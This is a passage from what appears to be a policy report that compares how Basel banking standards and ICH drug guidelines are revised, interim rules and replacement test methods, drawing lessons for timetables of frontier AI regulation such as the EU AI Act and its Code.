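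### The cryptoasset standard

Most Basel revisions concern loans and trades that change gradually. The Committee has come closest to regulating something that changes as quickly as AI in its standard for cryptoassets, which are digital assets such as bitcoin that depend on cryptography and a shared ledger.

The Committee published a discussion paper in December 2019 and a first full consultation in June 2021. Banks objected that the very high risk weights in the proposal would drive them out of the market. Pablo Hernández de Cos, then the Committee's chair, stood by the weights, arguing from the history of financial crises that authorities should act early when a largely unregulated kind of asset grows fast (*Basel chair stands by tough capital rules for crypto assets*). The Committee consulted again in June 2022 and issued the standard that December. Members had until 1 January 2025 to apply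 it, according to a note by the law firm CMS (2022).

The standard sorts cryptoassets into groups, and a great deal of money depends on the sorting. Assets in the strictest class get a risk weight of 1,250%. With the minimum ratio of 8%, a bank that holds $100 million of them needs

0.08 × 12.50 × $100 million = $100 million

of capital, so it cannot use any borrowed money at all. The same bank would need $8 million against ordinary company loans. Stablecoins, which are tokens designed to keep a fixed value such as one dollar, can get into a favourable class called Group 1b if they meet certain conditions. The weight then depends on who stands behind the coin and its reserves. If that weight were 20%, the bank would need $1.6 million, about a sixtieth of the strict requirement. A bank cannot check the conditions once and forget them either, since the text in the Basel Committee (2024) framework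 makes it screen its cryptoassets continually.

The Committee then changed the standard before anyone had to apply it. It postponed the due date by a year, to 1 January 2026. In July 2024 it revised the conditions for Group 1b and added templates that banks must use to disclose their holdings, with the same due date, as Regulation Tomorrow (2024) reported. One of the technical amendments of November 2024 altered the standard again. At the July 2024 meeting the Committee also discussed the risks that stablecoins pose to the financial system and judged that the existing framework broadly covered them, according to Ledger Insights' *Basel Committee updates bank crypto rules*.

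That judgment lasted sixteen months. Stablecoins grew quickly, and American policy towards the industry turned from suspicion to support. Investment Executive's *Basel Committee to accelerate crypto review* reported that trade groups asked for a pause earlier in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Stablecoin Surge Prompts Review of New Global Bank Crypto Rules* (2025) reported that regulators were discussing an overhaul by October, and that finance executives said banks had mostly read the standard as a signal to stay away from crypto.

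On 19 November 2025, six weeks before the due date, the Basel Committee (2025) agreed to speed up a review of selected parts of the standard. Its official reason was "recent cryptoasset market developments", but PYMNTS's *Basel Chair Calls for New Crypto Rules for Banks* reports that its chair, Erik Thedéen, told the *Financial Times* that day that the rules had to be rewritten because the United States and Britain had refused to enact them.

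The due date passed. In February 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) noted progress and promised an update later in the year. The governors endorsed the review in March, four months after it had begun, and the Committee repeated its promise in May. On 3 December it announced that the review was continuing and the update would come in the first quarter of 2027. According to FinWave Japan (2026), a digital finance news site, the Committee did not specify which parts it was reviewing and has not decided to change any of them. By then the accelerated review had lasted more than a year without producing a proposal.

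The biggest change was in the US government's position, and the British refusal made the problem worse. Changes in the technology explain part of the difficulty, since the stablecoin market was much larger in 2025 than in 2022, but the drafters had considered stablecoins from the start and rewrote the conditions for them in 2024. A committee that works by consensus and has no legal power could not have solved the problem with better foresight or faster drafting. It can bring the standard closer to what the Americans will accept, or accept that the standard is not global. Rules for frontier AI models face the same difficulty, because most of the leading developers are in one country.

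The episode also put members that kept their promises at a disadvantage. According to the Basel Committee, two jurisdictions adopted the cryptoasset framework in the year to September 2025. If the review changes the text, they will have to rewrite their rules, which countries that waited will avoid. Members will learn to wait if the committee often reopens its standards around the due date.

Even so, the delay has probably done less harm than a similar delay would in AI. Uncertainty kept banks that treated the standard as a warning mostly out of crypto while the regulators argued. An outdated AI safety code doesn't restrain developers in this way, because they can generally release a new model that falls outside the code's tests.

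### Checking who has adopted what

These adoption figures exist only because the Basel Committee collects them through its Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP). One of the programme's two main methods is a colour-coded dashboard that shows, for each standard, whether each member has published its rule and whether the rule is in force. Members supply the information themselves, so the dashboard depends on their cooperation. Russia's entry has not changed since September 2021.

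The second way, peer review, is slower and more thorough, and each review ends in a published report with a grade. In December 2025 the Basel Committee graded Britain's rules on stable funding and on large exposures (loans to a single borrower) "largely compliant", one notch below the top grade, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025).

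The grades have some effect, even though Basel's decisions aren't binding. *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment*, another Risk.net article, reports that the reviews had found 98 flaws in national versions of Basel III, 32 of them material, and that the authorities had dealt with most of them. This doesn't mean that the programme can make a country adopt a standard it dislikes. A government can correct a clause much more easily than it can pass a law that its own banks oppose, and a reviewer can't grade a rule that doesn't exist.

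The reviews also take years. Those on stable funding and large exposures ran from 2018 to 2025. The Committee began reviewing the revised risk weights and the leverage ratio in 2025 and expects to publish the last report in the second quarter of 2030, more than twelve years after the December 2017 text. A finding that late can still lead a country to correct its rule, but it is little help in judging whether the reform was sensible.

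Sometimes a review exposes a weakness in the standard itself. The reports on the stable funding rule kept finding the same departures in different countries, and in November 2025 the Committee decided to review that part of the standard. A country that departs from a clause alone has probably made a mistake or favoured its banks, but when many countries make the same departure, the clause may be the problem. Using the adoption checks to trigger revision was sensible and took little extra work, since the reviewers had already done the checking.

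ICH checks less formally, through an outside study it commissioned and a website that lists the status of each guideline for each regulator. It does not send teams of peers to grade a regulator's rules. A regulator can publish E6(R3) on the promised day while its inspectors still ask for the same paperwork as in 2005, and a list of publication dates will not show that.

Still, ICH has an advantage over Basel in getting its rules adopted. A drug company that files the same application in several countries quickly finds out if one regulator ignores an ICH guideline, because that regulator asks for another study. The study costs the company money, so it has good reason to complain. A bank whose government weakens a Basel standard saves money and keeps quiet. ICH can therefore rely on companies to report lapses, whereas Basel has to send inspectors. AI developers' incentives are more like those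 of the banks, since few developers would report a regulator for asking too little.

### Late standards and the EU's high-risk rules

A rule can also be late because something it depends on is late. The AI Act's duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants or judging who gets a loan, are separate from the duties for general-purpose models that the Code deals with. The high-risk duties were to begin on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and toys.

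The Act states these duties in general terms. It requires a risk management system and human oversight, for example, but leaves the detail to technical standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act. In May 2023 the Commission asked for the standards by the end of April 2025. They were not ready by then, so companies faced the prospect of legal duties that nobody had yet described in detail.

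On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties and tying the new dates to the arrival of the standards. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. The package that Parliament adopted on 16 June 2026, less than seven weeks before the first of the original deadlines, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending and to 2 August 2028 for products. Much as with the cryptoasset standard, companies that had bet on a delay came out ahead of those that had spent money to prepare on time.

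The case for the postponement is strong, because without standards each company would have had to guess how to comply, and large companies can guess better than small ones. But the experts who write the standards come largely from the companies that will have to meet them. If late standards automatically delay the law, those experts have a reason to work slowly, whether or not anyone acts on it. The fixed dates that the legislators chose are therefore better than the Commission's original idea in this respect.

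For general-purpose models, the Code did the job intended for standards, and the duties for those models began on time. Independent experts, working to a legal deadline, finished the Code in nine months. Standards committees would probably have taken several years. The experts had an easier task because they covered a few kinds of risk from a few companies, while the high-risk standards have to suit everything from schools to lifts. But they may have been faster mainly because they didn't have to wait for the rest of an industry to agree.

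### What a fast doubling time does to a timetable

The evaluation group METR reported in November 2026 that one measure of AI ability, the length of the mostly software tasks that models can complete half the time, was doubling about every 3.6 months. Length here means the time that a skilled person would need. If the rate holds, after *t* months the measure has grown by a factor of

2^(*t* / 3.6).

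Six months contain 1.67 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 3. Twelve months give a factor of about 10, and 24 months about 100. The next table applies the same formula to some of the periods described above.

| Period | Months | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| Basel technical amendments of 2024, from proposal to final text | about 4 | 2 |
| EU Code, from start of drafting to final text | about 9 | 6 |
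| Basel's accelerated cryptoasset review, up to 3 December 2026 | 12.5 | 11 |
| Postponement of the EU's first high-risk duties | 16 | 22 |
| Basel cryptoasset standard, from first consultation to final text | 18 | 32 |

If the curve held for the five years that Basel II took from proposal to text, the length of tasks models can finish would grow by a factor of about 100,000. It would go from up to 27 hours now to 2.7 million hours, or well over a thousand years of full-time work for one person. That result is a reason not to extend the curve so far, but it does show that trimming a few months cannot fix a process that takes five years.

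The formula is more useful for fixed thresholds. Suppose a drafter sets a threshold at twice what today's best models can do, with stricter duties above it. Models will cross it in 3.6 months, so if drafting takes nine months, they will have passed it before it is published. To stay ahead of the best models through nine months of drafting and a year in force, the threshold would have to be 2^(21/3.6), or about 57 times today's level. The danger might well begin below a threshold that high.

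Drafters can update their evidence as they write, so they need not lose the whole factor. A rule's age therefore depends on when its wording could last change. The text of the Code was final on 10 July 2025, and fines became possible on 2 August 2026, nearly thirteen months later. At the current rate, growth over that period is a factor of almost 12, about twice the growth during drafting. If the Code then runs for two years before a new version replaces it, the evidence behind it will be at least 24 months old by then, and the factor will be 100 or more.

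All of this concerns one measure, which can grow without an equal growth in risk. The choice of unit also affects how fast a model appears to improve. Hours of human work can double indefinitely, but a score capped at 100% cannot grow tenfold from 50%, even if it describes the same model. METR's tasks are mostly about software, so they are poor evidence about laboratory skills, for example. A model that completes a task half the time is useful to an attacker who can keep retrying, but much less so to one whose first failure sets off an alarm.

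Harm also requires things that a model cannot supply. Suppose an attacker must produce a sound plan and then obtain a controlled material. Without much help the chances are, say, 20% for the plan and 5% for the material, so the attack succeeds 1% of the time. If a model with a tenfold longer time horizon raises the first chance to 80%, the attack succeeds 4% of the time, a fourfold increase. Even a perfect planner could not raise this above 5%, because the material is still hard to get. Defenders also use the same models. In May 2026, members of the Basel Committee noted that frontier AI models could help banks find their own weak points, and that malicious use might change the speed and scale of attacks.

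Risk can also grow faster than the measure. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, Mythos Preview completed only about 38% more steps on average than the best earlier model, yet it was the first to take over the whole network. Nearly all the harm to the network's owner depends on the last few steps. A rule-maker can therefore use a doubling time to decide how soon to review a rule, but needs new evidence about the threat to decide whether to change it.

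## Interim guidance and how it ends

Because full revisions take years, a regulator that sees a rule failing often first issues interim guidance, which is meant to apply only until a full revision replaces it. Interim guidance is easy to confuse with three other instruments. A clarification explains a rule without changing it and is not meant to be replaced. A transition period gives firms time to meet a rule whose final text already exists. An authority makes an emergency rule quickly, skipping consultation or other steps because harm is close, and the rule may be temporary or permanent. The emergency updates proposed for the EU Code would be an example.

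One document can combine several of these. In 2019 the EU gave makers of some blood pressure medicines a two-year transition period to clean up their manufacturing, and set looser impurity limits as interim guidance for those two years. Interim guidance can also temporarily relax an existing rule, usually because strictly enforcing the rule would do more harm than breaking it.

### The clearing-house rule of 2012

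When one side of a trade fails, the clearing house covers the loss partly from a default fund that its member banks pay into. Before 2012 banks needed no capital against their exposures to clearing houses, although governments had been pushing more trades through clearing houses since the financial crisis. The Basel Committee's *Capital requirements for bank exposures to central counterparties* (2012) set an interim rule for these exposures, so that countries could implement all of Basel III while the Committee worked on a better one.

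The rule gave a bank's trades with a well-supervised clearing house a risk weight of 2%. A bank with $100 million of such exposures needed

0.08 × 0.02 × $100 million = $160,000

of capital, against $8 million for the same amount in ordinary company loans. The default fund was harder. The Committee had consulted twice on a detailed method without settling the matter, so it let banks choose between that method and a flat weight of 1,250%, with a cap linked to the size of the bank's trades.

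The rule took effect in January 2013, according to Orrick's *Basel Committee Interim Rules on Bank Exposure to CCPs*. Interim Basel standards, like final ones, have no legal force until each country adopts them. The Reserve Bank of India's *RBI Releases Draft Guidelines on Capital requirements for bank exposures* invited comments on the Indian version until the end of January. The Committee also had to issue a second spreadsheet for the default-fund calculation in December 2012, a month after the first, because the first could handle only 80 clearing members.

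By June 2013, the Basel Committee's *Capital treatment of bank exposures to central counterparties* (2013) reported evidence of faults that had emerged when the rule was applied. Banks could end up with very little capital against some clearing houses. In other cases they might need more than if they had traded without a clearing house, which discouraged the central clearing that governments wanted. The Committee proposed changes and measured their likely effect on banks. In April 2014, its *Capital requirements for bank exposures to central counterparties* (2014) replaced the two options with a single method and added an explicit cap on the total charge.

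The Committee took 21 months to get from the interim text to the final one, which is quick by its standards. But the interim rule stayed in force until the final text took effect on 1 January 2017, so supervisors spent three and a half years applying a rule whose faults the Committee had already described in public.

### Basel 2.5 and the temporary floors

In July 2009, ten months after the collapse of Lehman Brothers, the Committee issued a patch to its rules known as Basel 2.5. According to the Basel Committee, it tightened the treatment of complex securitisations, credit lines to off-balance-sheet vehicles, and trading. Since the 1996 amendment, banks had based their trading capital on value-at-risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only one time in a hundred. Their models estimated it from recent price movements, so it was low after several calm years.

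Basel 2.5 kept the models but made banks add a second value-at-risk, calculated from a year of severe losses. The rule multiplied each figure by at least 3. For a portfolio with an ordinary value-at-risk of $10 million and a stressed one of $25 million, the capital for this part of the risk rose from

3 × $10 million = $30 million

to

3 × $10 million + 3 × $25 million = $105 million.

This was a large and fairly quick improvement, but it kept value-at-risk as the basic measure, which does not measure how bad the worst one per cent of outcomes would be. The Committee therefore began a fundamental review of the trading rules, and published a replacement in 2016 that it revised in 2019. Adoption was delayed, and in early December 2026 large banks in the United States, the EU and Britain still calculated their trading capital largely by the 2009 method.

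The temporary floors of Basel II had the opposite purpose. They kept part of an old rule in force while a new one was tested in practice. The Committee did not want capital to drop suddenly when banks switched to their own credit risk models, so a bank had to hold at least a certain percentage of what it would have needed under Basel I. For banks with the simpler kind of credit model, the floor was 95% in 2007, 90% in 2008 and 80% in 2009. If a bank needed $100 million under Basel I but its models gave $60 million, it had to hold $95 million, then $90 million, then $80 million. After that it could hold $60 million.

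The 2004 text allowed the Committee to keep the floors after 2009 if problems emerged. Because of the financial crisis, the Committee extended them in July 2009 without setting a new end date. In 2010 the US Congress told its regulators to make a floor of this kind permanent, while the EU's floor expired on 31 December 2017, the end date set in EU law. The Committee had agreed on a successor, the permanent output floor, only that month, and EU banks did not have to apply it until January 2025.

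### Answers, small updates and an addendum

Most of what the two bodies publish between revisions is not interim. When banks or supervisors ask what a paragraph means, the Basel Committee publishes an answer and shows it next to that paragraph in its consolidated framework, a single online text of all its standards. An answer needs no expiry date, because drafters can write it into the next version, as they did with the clearing-house rule in 2014.

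*ICH Advances Three Guidance Documents* (Brennan, 2016) describes how ICH used three of its procedures in a single week in late 2016. ICH released for comment a 19-page Q&A on Q11, the guideline on making active ingredients, explaining how companies should choose and justify their starting materials. It also updated Q3C, the list of solvent limits, by changing the limit for one solvent and adding another solvent. Both were meant to last. The third document was the addendum to E6, the good clinical practice guideline.

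The addendum patched a text that needed rewriting, though ICH did not call it interim. Three years later ICH agreed to rewrite the whole text, and the new version replaced the addendum in 2025. ICH did not adopt the annex on trials that use data from outside the usual clinics until June 2026, as *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported.

The patch may have delayed the rewrite by reducing the pressure for it, or hastened it because people who worked with the patch saw its shortcomings. The record is consistent with both explanations. Either way, companies had to adapt their procedures twice in about nine years.

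### Nitrosamines in blood pressure medicines

In June 2018 a manufacturer told European regulators that its valsartan, a widely used blood pressure medicine, contained NDMA. NDMA is a nitrosamine, one of a family of chemicals that cause cancer in animals and probably in people. EMA's *Nitrosamine impurities in human medicines* (2025) explains that manufacturers used sodium nitrite to destroy a leftover reagent, and that a common solvent in the same mixture could break down into a substance that reacts with nitrite to form NDMA. Routine tests had missed the NDMA because nobody expected it. The EU opened a review on 5 July and extended it in September to four other medicines in the same class, the sartans.

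ICH already had a guideline on impurities that damage DNA, called M7. It accepted an extra lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100,000 and singled out nitrosamines as especially dangerous, but it set no daily limits for them, as Eglovitch (2024), in *ICH announces forthcoming documents on nitrosamine impurities, RWD*, noted. It did contain a method for calculating one. The method starts from the daily dose that gives tumours to half the animals in a long study and assumes that risk falls in proportion to the dose. Going from a risk of 1 in 2 to a risk of 1 in 100,000 means dividing the dose by 50,000. For NDMA the starting dose is about 0.096 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so the limit for a person of 50 kilograms is

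0.096 × 50 ÷ 50,000 = 0.000096 milligrams, or 96 nanograms, a day.

For NDEA, a second nitrosamine found in some sartans, the same sum gives 26.5 nanograms.

Regulators could therefore set interim limits without waiting for ICH. The FDA had done so by December 2018, in a table that PharmaCompass' *FDA’s Interim Limits for NDMA and NDEA in Angiotensin II Receptor Blockers* (2018) reproduces. The European Medicines Agency finished its review in January 2019 with the same two daily limits, and the European Commission made the conclusions legally binding in April. The American limits took about six months, and the binding European decision took about ten.

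To set the concentration a factory could allow, regulators divided the daily limit for NDMA, 96 nanograms, by the highest daily dose of each medicine. For valsartan, the highest dose is 320 milligrams, which gives a limit of 0.3 parts per million. For candesartan, it is 32 milligrams, which gives 3 parts per million. For losartan, European regulators assumed a dose of 150 milligrams and US regulators assumed 100, so their limits were 0.64 and 0.96 parts per million. A batch of losartan with 0.8 parts per million would therefore have failed in Europe and passed in the United States, even though both used the same daily limit.

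EMA's *Sartan medicines* estimates that if 100,000 patients had taken the most contaminated valsartan at the highest dose every day for six years, NDMA might have caused 22 extra cancers over their lifetimes. About half of all people in the EU get cancer at some point. The agency still wanted no measurable nitrosamines, so it planned to replace the interim limits after two years with a limit of 0.03 parts per million for every sartan. That would have been ten times stricter for valsartan and a hundred times stricter for candesartan.

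Meanwhile, the FDA had to loosen a limit temporarily. In March 2019 a third nitrosamine, NMBA, turned up in losartan, and enforcing a strict limit risked causing a shortage. The FDA's interim limit was 0.96 parts per million, but for six months it would accept batches with up to 9.82, according to FDAnews' *FDA Raises Impurity Threshold to Address Losartan Shortage* (2019). A patient taking 100 milligrams of losartan a day could then take in 982 nanograms of NMBA instead of 96. The FDA judged batches between the two limits case by case, and the manufacturer Vivimed recalled batches above the higher one, according to the FDA's updates. For a patient who might otherwise go without treatment for high blood pressure, a few months of extra exposure was probably the smaller risk.

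The European interim limits did not end as planned. Nitrosamines had turned up in other medicines, including the heartburn drug ranitidine, and in September 2019 the EMA began a review of all human medicines. The review concluded in June 2020 with limits based on M7's 1-in-100,000 risk. In November the agency aligned the limits for sartans with these, as EMA's *Nitrosamines* announced, and applied them to the finished tablets instead of the active ingredient. The limits of 96 and 26.5 nanograms remained, according to CMDh's *Questions & Answers on implementation of outcome of Art. 31 referral* (2021). They replaced the limit of 0.03 parts per million planned for April 2021. The European Pharmacopoeia, the official book of quality tests for medicines, included the temporary limits from January 2020, as EDQM's *Control of nitrosamine impurities in sartans* records, and dropped them from 1 April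 2021.

By then, regulators were increasingly receiving reports of nitrosamines that form from the medicine's own molecule, sometimes after the tablet is made. By one estimate, around 40% of marketed medicines may be at risk of forming them. Manufacturers cannot remove the vulnerable part of the molecule, because the medicine does not work without it. Most of these nitrosamines had not been studied in animals, so European regulators applied a default limit of 18 nanograms a day.

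In July 2023 the EMA and its international partners replaced that default with five categories, based on the chemical structure of the nitrosamine. The daily limits are 18 nanograms for the most dangerous category, 100 and 400 for the next two, and 1,500 for the two least dangerous. The limit for an impurity moved from the default into one of the last two rose 83-fold. More than 170 limits had been published by July 2025. European regulators may also permit higher levels for up to three years while a company fixes its product, and in June 2025 they agreed to consider longer extensions case by case, according to EMA (2025).

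The EMA publishes all this as questions and answers with appendices, and *EMA/CMDh* reports that the main document had reached its 23rd revision by October 2025. The answers are presented as clarifications, but they contain limits that companies could not have worked out from the original rule. Publishing limits this way allowed regulators to revise them quickly as the science developed, but companies had to meet requirements that kept changing.

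ICH took up the matter only in June 2024, six years after the discovery, when its Assembly agreed to write an addendum to M7. The addendum will follow the formal five-step procedure, while ICH will use the quicker maintenance procedure to agree on individual limits. The addendum will cover these limits, laboratory tests for DNA damage, medicines that contain several nitrosamines, and higher limits for short treatments. The working group's October 2024 plan, which *ICH M7 & Nitrosamines Impurities -Updates* reproduces, schedules a public draft for May 2027 and adoption for May 2028, almost ten years after the first report. On the same online forum for nitrosamine specialists, a commenter under Yosukemino's post *Addendum to ICH M7 on Risk Assessment and Control of N-Nitrosamine Impurities* complained that this was too slow because existing limits threatened access to important medicines.

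The interim limits made the slow pace tolerable. Regulators from different countries had coordinated through two informal groups, set up in 2019 and 2020, so their approach was fairly consistent before ICH began drafting. The EMA concludes that few products became unavailable and that patients were not unduly exposed. It is judging its own work, and the 2018 recalls did cause critical shortages, but the later record seems to support its conclusion.

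### Do temporary rules become permanent?

People often say that nothing is as permanent as a temporary rule. The cases here support a weaker claim.

| Interim measure | Planned end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Basel II floors | End of 2009 | Extended; permanent in the United States, lapsed in the EU at the end of 2017 |
| Basel 2.5 trading rules | When the review of trading rules was complete | New text in 2016, revised in 2019; old method still in use in the largest markets in 2026 |
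| Clearing-house rule | When a better method was ready | Replaced in the Basel text on 1 January 2017; some members took longer |
| E6 addendum | None | Replaced in 2025 |
| EU limits for sartans | April 2021 | Daily limits kept, stricter successor dropped |
| EU higher limits during repairs | Three years for each | Regulators may extend them case by case |

The clearing-house rule and the addendum ended once someone had finished a replacement. The trading rules survived even though their replacement existed, because the largest members did not apply it. Banks' incentives probably mattered. Some banks were paying too much under the interim clearing-house rule, so they had a reason to welcome the new one, whereas many banks expected the new trading rules to cost them more.

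The interim sartan limits became permanent because they were better than the stricter limits meant to replace them. The interim limits were based on an estimate of cancer risk, while the stricter ones were meant to ensure no measurable impurity. If the agency had adopted the stricter limits as planned, it might have caused shortages for a benefit too small to detect.

Six cases are too few to estimate how often temporary measures become permanent. The sample is probably also biased towards those that do, because a measure that ends quietly after six months leaves little to write about.

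### Should interim rules have an expiry date?

The main argument for an expiry date is that it forces a decision, because someone has to argue in public for keeping the interim rule. Without a date, the people who wrote the rule move on to other work, and it stays because changing it takes effort. Firms may also accept a rough rule more readily if they know it will end, which makes it easier to issue one quickly.

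The main argument against an expiry date is that the rule may lapse before its replacement is ready, as the EU's Basel I floor did. That floor required the bank in the earlier example to hold $80 million on the last day of 2017 and allowed it to hold $60 million the next day. Other capital rules still applied, so the real drop may have been smaller, but the EU had no floor of this kind for seven years. An expiry date can also give firms that would prefer no rule a reason to obstruct the replacement. A company also has little reason to buy equipment or train staff for a rule that may disappear within a year.

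Extensions avoid the gap but weaken the deadline. In 2019 the EU gave companies three years to check their chemical medicines for nitrosamines and make any necessary changes. It later moved the final deadline to October 2023 because sufficiently sensitive tests were hard to develop. That was a good reason, but firms that see deadlines move will start to expect extensions.

If interim guidance expires with nothing to replace it, firms that dislike regulation benefit from delay. The EU's original plan for the sartans had a stricter limit as the default, which gave companies a strong reason to help regulators settle on something better before April 2021. Such a default works only if people believe it will take effect, and this one was hard to believe because it would have required candesartan to be a hundred times cleaner than the risk calculation did.

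An expiry date therefore suits a relaxation, such as the FDA's higher losartan limit, better than a safeguard, such as a capital floor. If the regulator forgets about either one, the stricter rule should apply. In 2014 the Basel Committee sensibly chose to continue its interim clearing-house rule until the day its replacement applied. A fixed date for a published review would add the pressure that an open-ended rule lacks, although a body that wants to avoid the work can still publish a thin review.

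For frontier models, keeping an old safeguard also has a drawback. The clearing-house rule was in force for four years. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR reported in November 2026, it would double about 13 times in four years. Suppose an interim rule tells developers to run a particular hacking test, and after a year every new model gets nearly full marks. A developer that keeps running the test complies with the rule but cannot tell from the results which models are more dangerous. If the whole rule expires, developers need not test at all. A drafter can avoid both outcomes by putting an expiry date on the choice of test but not on the duty to test. If the authority has not named another test by that date, developers must find and justify one themselves.

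## Replacing a test method

Scores on an old test do not carry over to its replacement. Suppose a code requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 60 or more on a hacking test. The authority adopts a harder test, and a model that scored 65 last year now scores 45. The model is as dangerous as before, but the code no longer requires the safeguards. The authority has to work out which score on the new test corresponds to 60 on the old one, and it may have to reopen decisions about models that passed the old test.

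The careful way to replace a test method is to run the old and new tests on the same cases for a time, which is called parallel running. This is expensive and can be very slow. ICH took ten years to let companies skip a cancer test in rats, and then only for some medicines.

### Predicting the two-year rat study

Companies normally have to test a medicine for cancer risk if patients will take it for six months or more. From 1997 the ICH guideline S1B recommended a two-year study in rats and a second study in mice, which could be shorter if the company used a genetically modified strain. The rat study is slow, and some tumours arise in rats by mechanisms that do not matter in people.

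Old records suggested that companies could often skip the two-year rat study. Researchers checked 182 compounds from 13 companies for three warning signs: suspicious tissue changes in shorter rat studies, effects on hormones, and damage to genes. When all three were absent, the two-year study found no tumours 82% of the time, and the researchers doubted that the tumours in the other 18% meant much for people. But they already knew the rat results, and a method nearly always looks better on cases whose answers are known.

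ICH's expert group therefore asked companies to make predictions in advance. *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study* (Bourcier, McGovern and colleagues, 2024) reported the outcome for the regulators. Before or during the two-year rat study, and without using its interim results, a company wrote an assessment that predicted the tumours and put the compound into one of four categories. The deadline was 18 months into the rat study until June 2016, when the regulators cut it to 14 months to reduce bias. Each regulator judged the assessment separately, without knowing the company or the compound. When the rat study ended, the regulators classified its result before they looked at the prediction again.

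By December 2017, 25 companies had submitted 49 assessments. The regulators excluded one that contained interim data and never received the rat reports for three others, which left 45 cases.

| Regulators' category | Cases | Unanimous | Tumours in rat study | No tumours | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: likely to cause cancer in people | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2: risk uncertain, rat study useful | 18 | 15 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
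| 3a: tumours likely in rats, but irrelevant to people | 12 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 3b: tumours unlikely in rats or people | 12 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 2 |

For a compound in category 3a or 3b, the rat study should add nothing. Companies put 31 of the 45 compounds in these categories. At least one regulator agreed in 24 of those cases (77%), and all the participating regulators agreed in 12. A company that wants to sell everywhere needs every regulator to agree, so the regulators concluded that companies could have skipped about 12 of the 45 rat studies, or 27%.

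That figure could be too high or too low. Companies chose which compounds to submit, and ICH had told them that cases in categories 3a and 3b mattered most, so the sample probably contains more easy cases than usual. But the regulators sometimes refused because information was missing, which a company could supply in a real application. They rejected the company's view outright in seven cases. The rat study found no tumours in four of these and gave a positive or unclear result in the other three.

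The most instructive failure was case 122, a heart medicine that the company and the regulators all expected to cause no tumours. The two-year study found cancer of the uterus in rats at about twice the exposure expected in patients. The six-month study had already shown enlarged uteruses, but nobody had treated this as a warning sign, as regulators now do. Nobody knows whether the tumours would have mattered for people, but without the rat study nobody would have investigated the question. One miss in 12 unanimous cases gives a very rough estimate of the error rate, which could be below 1% or close to 40%.

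The regulators did not treat the rat study as the truth either. In case 139 the rats developed a leukaemia that nobody had predicted, at 66 times the exposure of patients, but the regulators still thought the human risk was low. They cared mainly about whether the old test would have changed their decision, which is a better question for a parallel run than whether the two methods agree.

ICH began the process in 2012 and published the addendum to S1B in August 2022. The FDA's version, *S1B(R1) addendum to S1B testing for carcinogenicity of pharmaceuticals*, recommends, but does not require, criteria for judging whether a two-year rat study is likely to add value. Companies can still run the rat study, and nobody had to convert old results. The parallel run cost little because the companies needed the rat studies anyway, but it could go only as fast as those studies.

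### A shortcut for the heart-rhythm trial

ICH used a question-and-answer document to change the test in E14, its 2005 guideline on medicines that disturb the heart's rhythm. Some medicines lengthen the QT interval, part of the heartbeat on an electrocardiogram, which can occasionally cause a fatal arrhythmia. E14 recommended a dedicated trial in which healthy volunteers take the medicine at normal and high doses, a placebo, and a drug known to lengthen the interval slightly. Regulators start to worry when the average lengthening is about 5 milliseconds. The result is reassuring if the upper confidence limit for the lengthening stays below 10 milliseconds.

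In December 2015 ICH revised the answers so that companies could use concentration–response analysis instead. A company records the volunteers' heartbeats in an early trial that it would run anyway, measures how much of the drug is in their blood at the same times, and fits a line. If the interval lengthens by 2 milliseconds for every 100 nanograms per millilitre, and patients reach at most 300, the predicted effect is 6 milliseconds. The company checks whether the upper confidence limit for that prediction is below 10 milliseconds. Researchers had already tried the method on six marketed drugs with known effects, five that lengthen the interval and one that does not. With only 20 volunteers, it gave the right answer for all six.

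Both methods estimate the same quantity in milliseconds, so the 10-millisecond limit did not have to change, which made the quick route possible. A limit stated as a score on one particular test would have needed a conversion first. The disadvantage of the quick route is that someone who reads only the 2005 guideline will still plan a dedicated trial.

The drug with a known effect shows whether the trial is sensitive enough to clear the new medicine. If the trial fails to detect that effect, it could also miss one from the new medicine. Many early trials don't include such a drug, and the revised answers let companies leave it out if they have data at concentrations well above those that patients will reach.

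### From value-at-risk to expected shortfall

The Basel Committee went further with its trading rules and changed the quantity that banks measure. In October 2013 its *Fundamental review of the trading book* proposed replacing value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only one time in a hundred, with expected shortfall. The Committee adopted expected shortfall at the 97.5% level, which is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of outcomes.

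In a sample of 200 trading days, the worst 1% is two days, so value-at-risk is the third-largest loss. The worst 2.5% is five days, so expected shortfall is the average of the five largest losses.

| Portfolio | Five largest losses ($ million) | Value-at-risk ($ million) | Expected shortfall ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 11, 10, 9, 8 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 60, 33, 10, 9, 8 | 10 | 24 |

Value-at-risk is the same for both portfolios, although B lost five times as much as A on its worst day. A trader judged by value-at-risk can therefore take on the risk of rare, enormous losses without raising the measured risk.

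Setting expected shortfall at 97.5% made the change easier to absorb. If gains and losses follow a bell curve, it gives almost the same figure as value-at-risk at 99% (2.34 standard deviations against 2.33). Expected shortfall gives a noticeably higher figure for portfolios with extreme losses, where value-at-risk failed. Anyone revising an AI threshold could similarly set the new one so that ordinary models stay on the same side of it and those the old test misjudged change sides.

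The Committee also kept value-at-risk for checking the models. A bank can count the days on which it lost more than its value-at-risk. In a year of 250 trading days there should be two or three, and a bank with ten almost certainly has a bad model. Expected shortfall is harder to check this way because it is an average of losses on days that rarely occur.

### Seventeen banks and the same portfolios

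A better measure helps little if every bank calculates it differently. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) describes an exercise in which 17 banks from nine jurisdictions used their own models to calculate capital requirements for identical hypothetical portfolios. For the two most diversified portfolios, the requirements had a standard deviation of 24% to 30% of the average. If the average was $100 million, a bank could easily calculate $75 million or $125 million for the same holdings.

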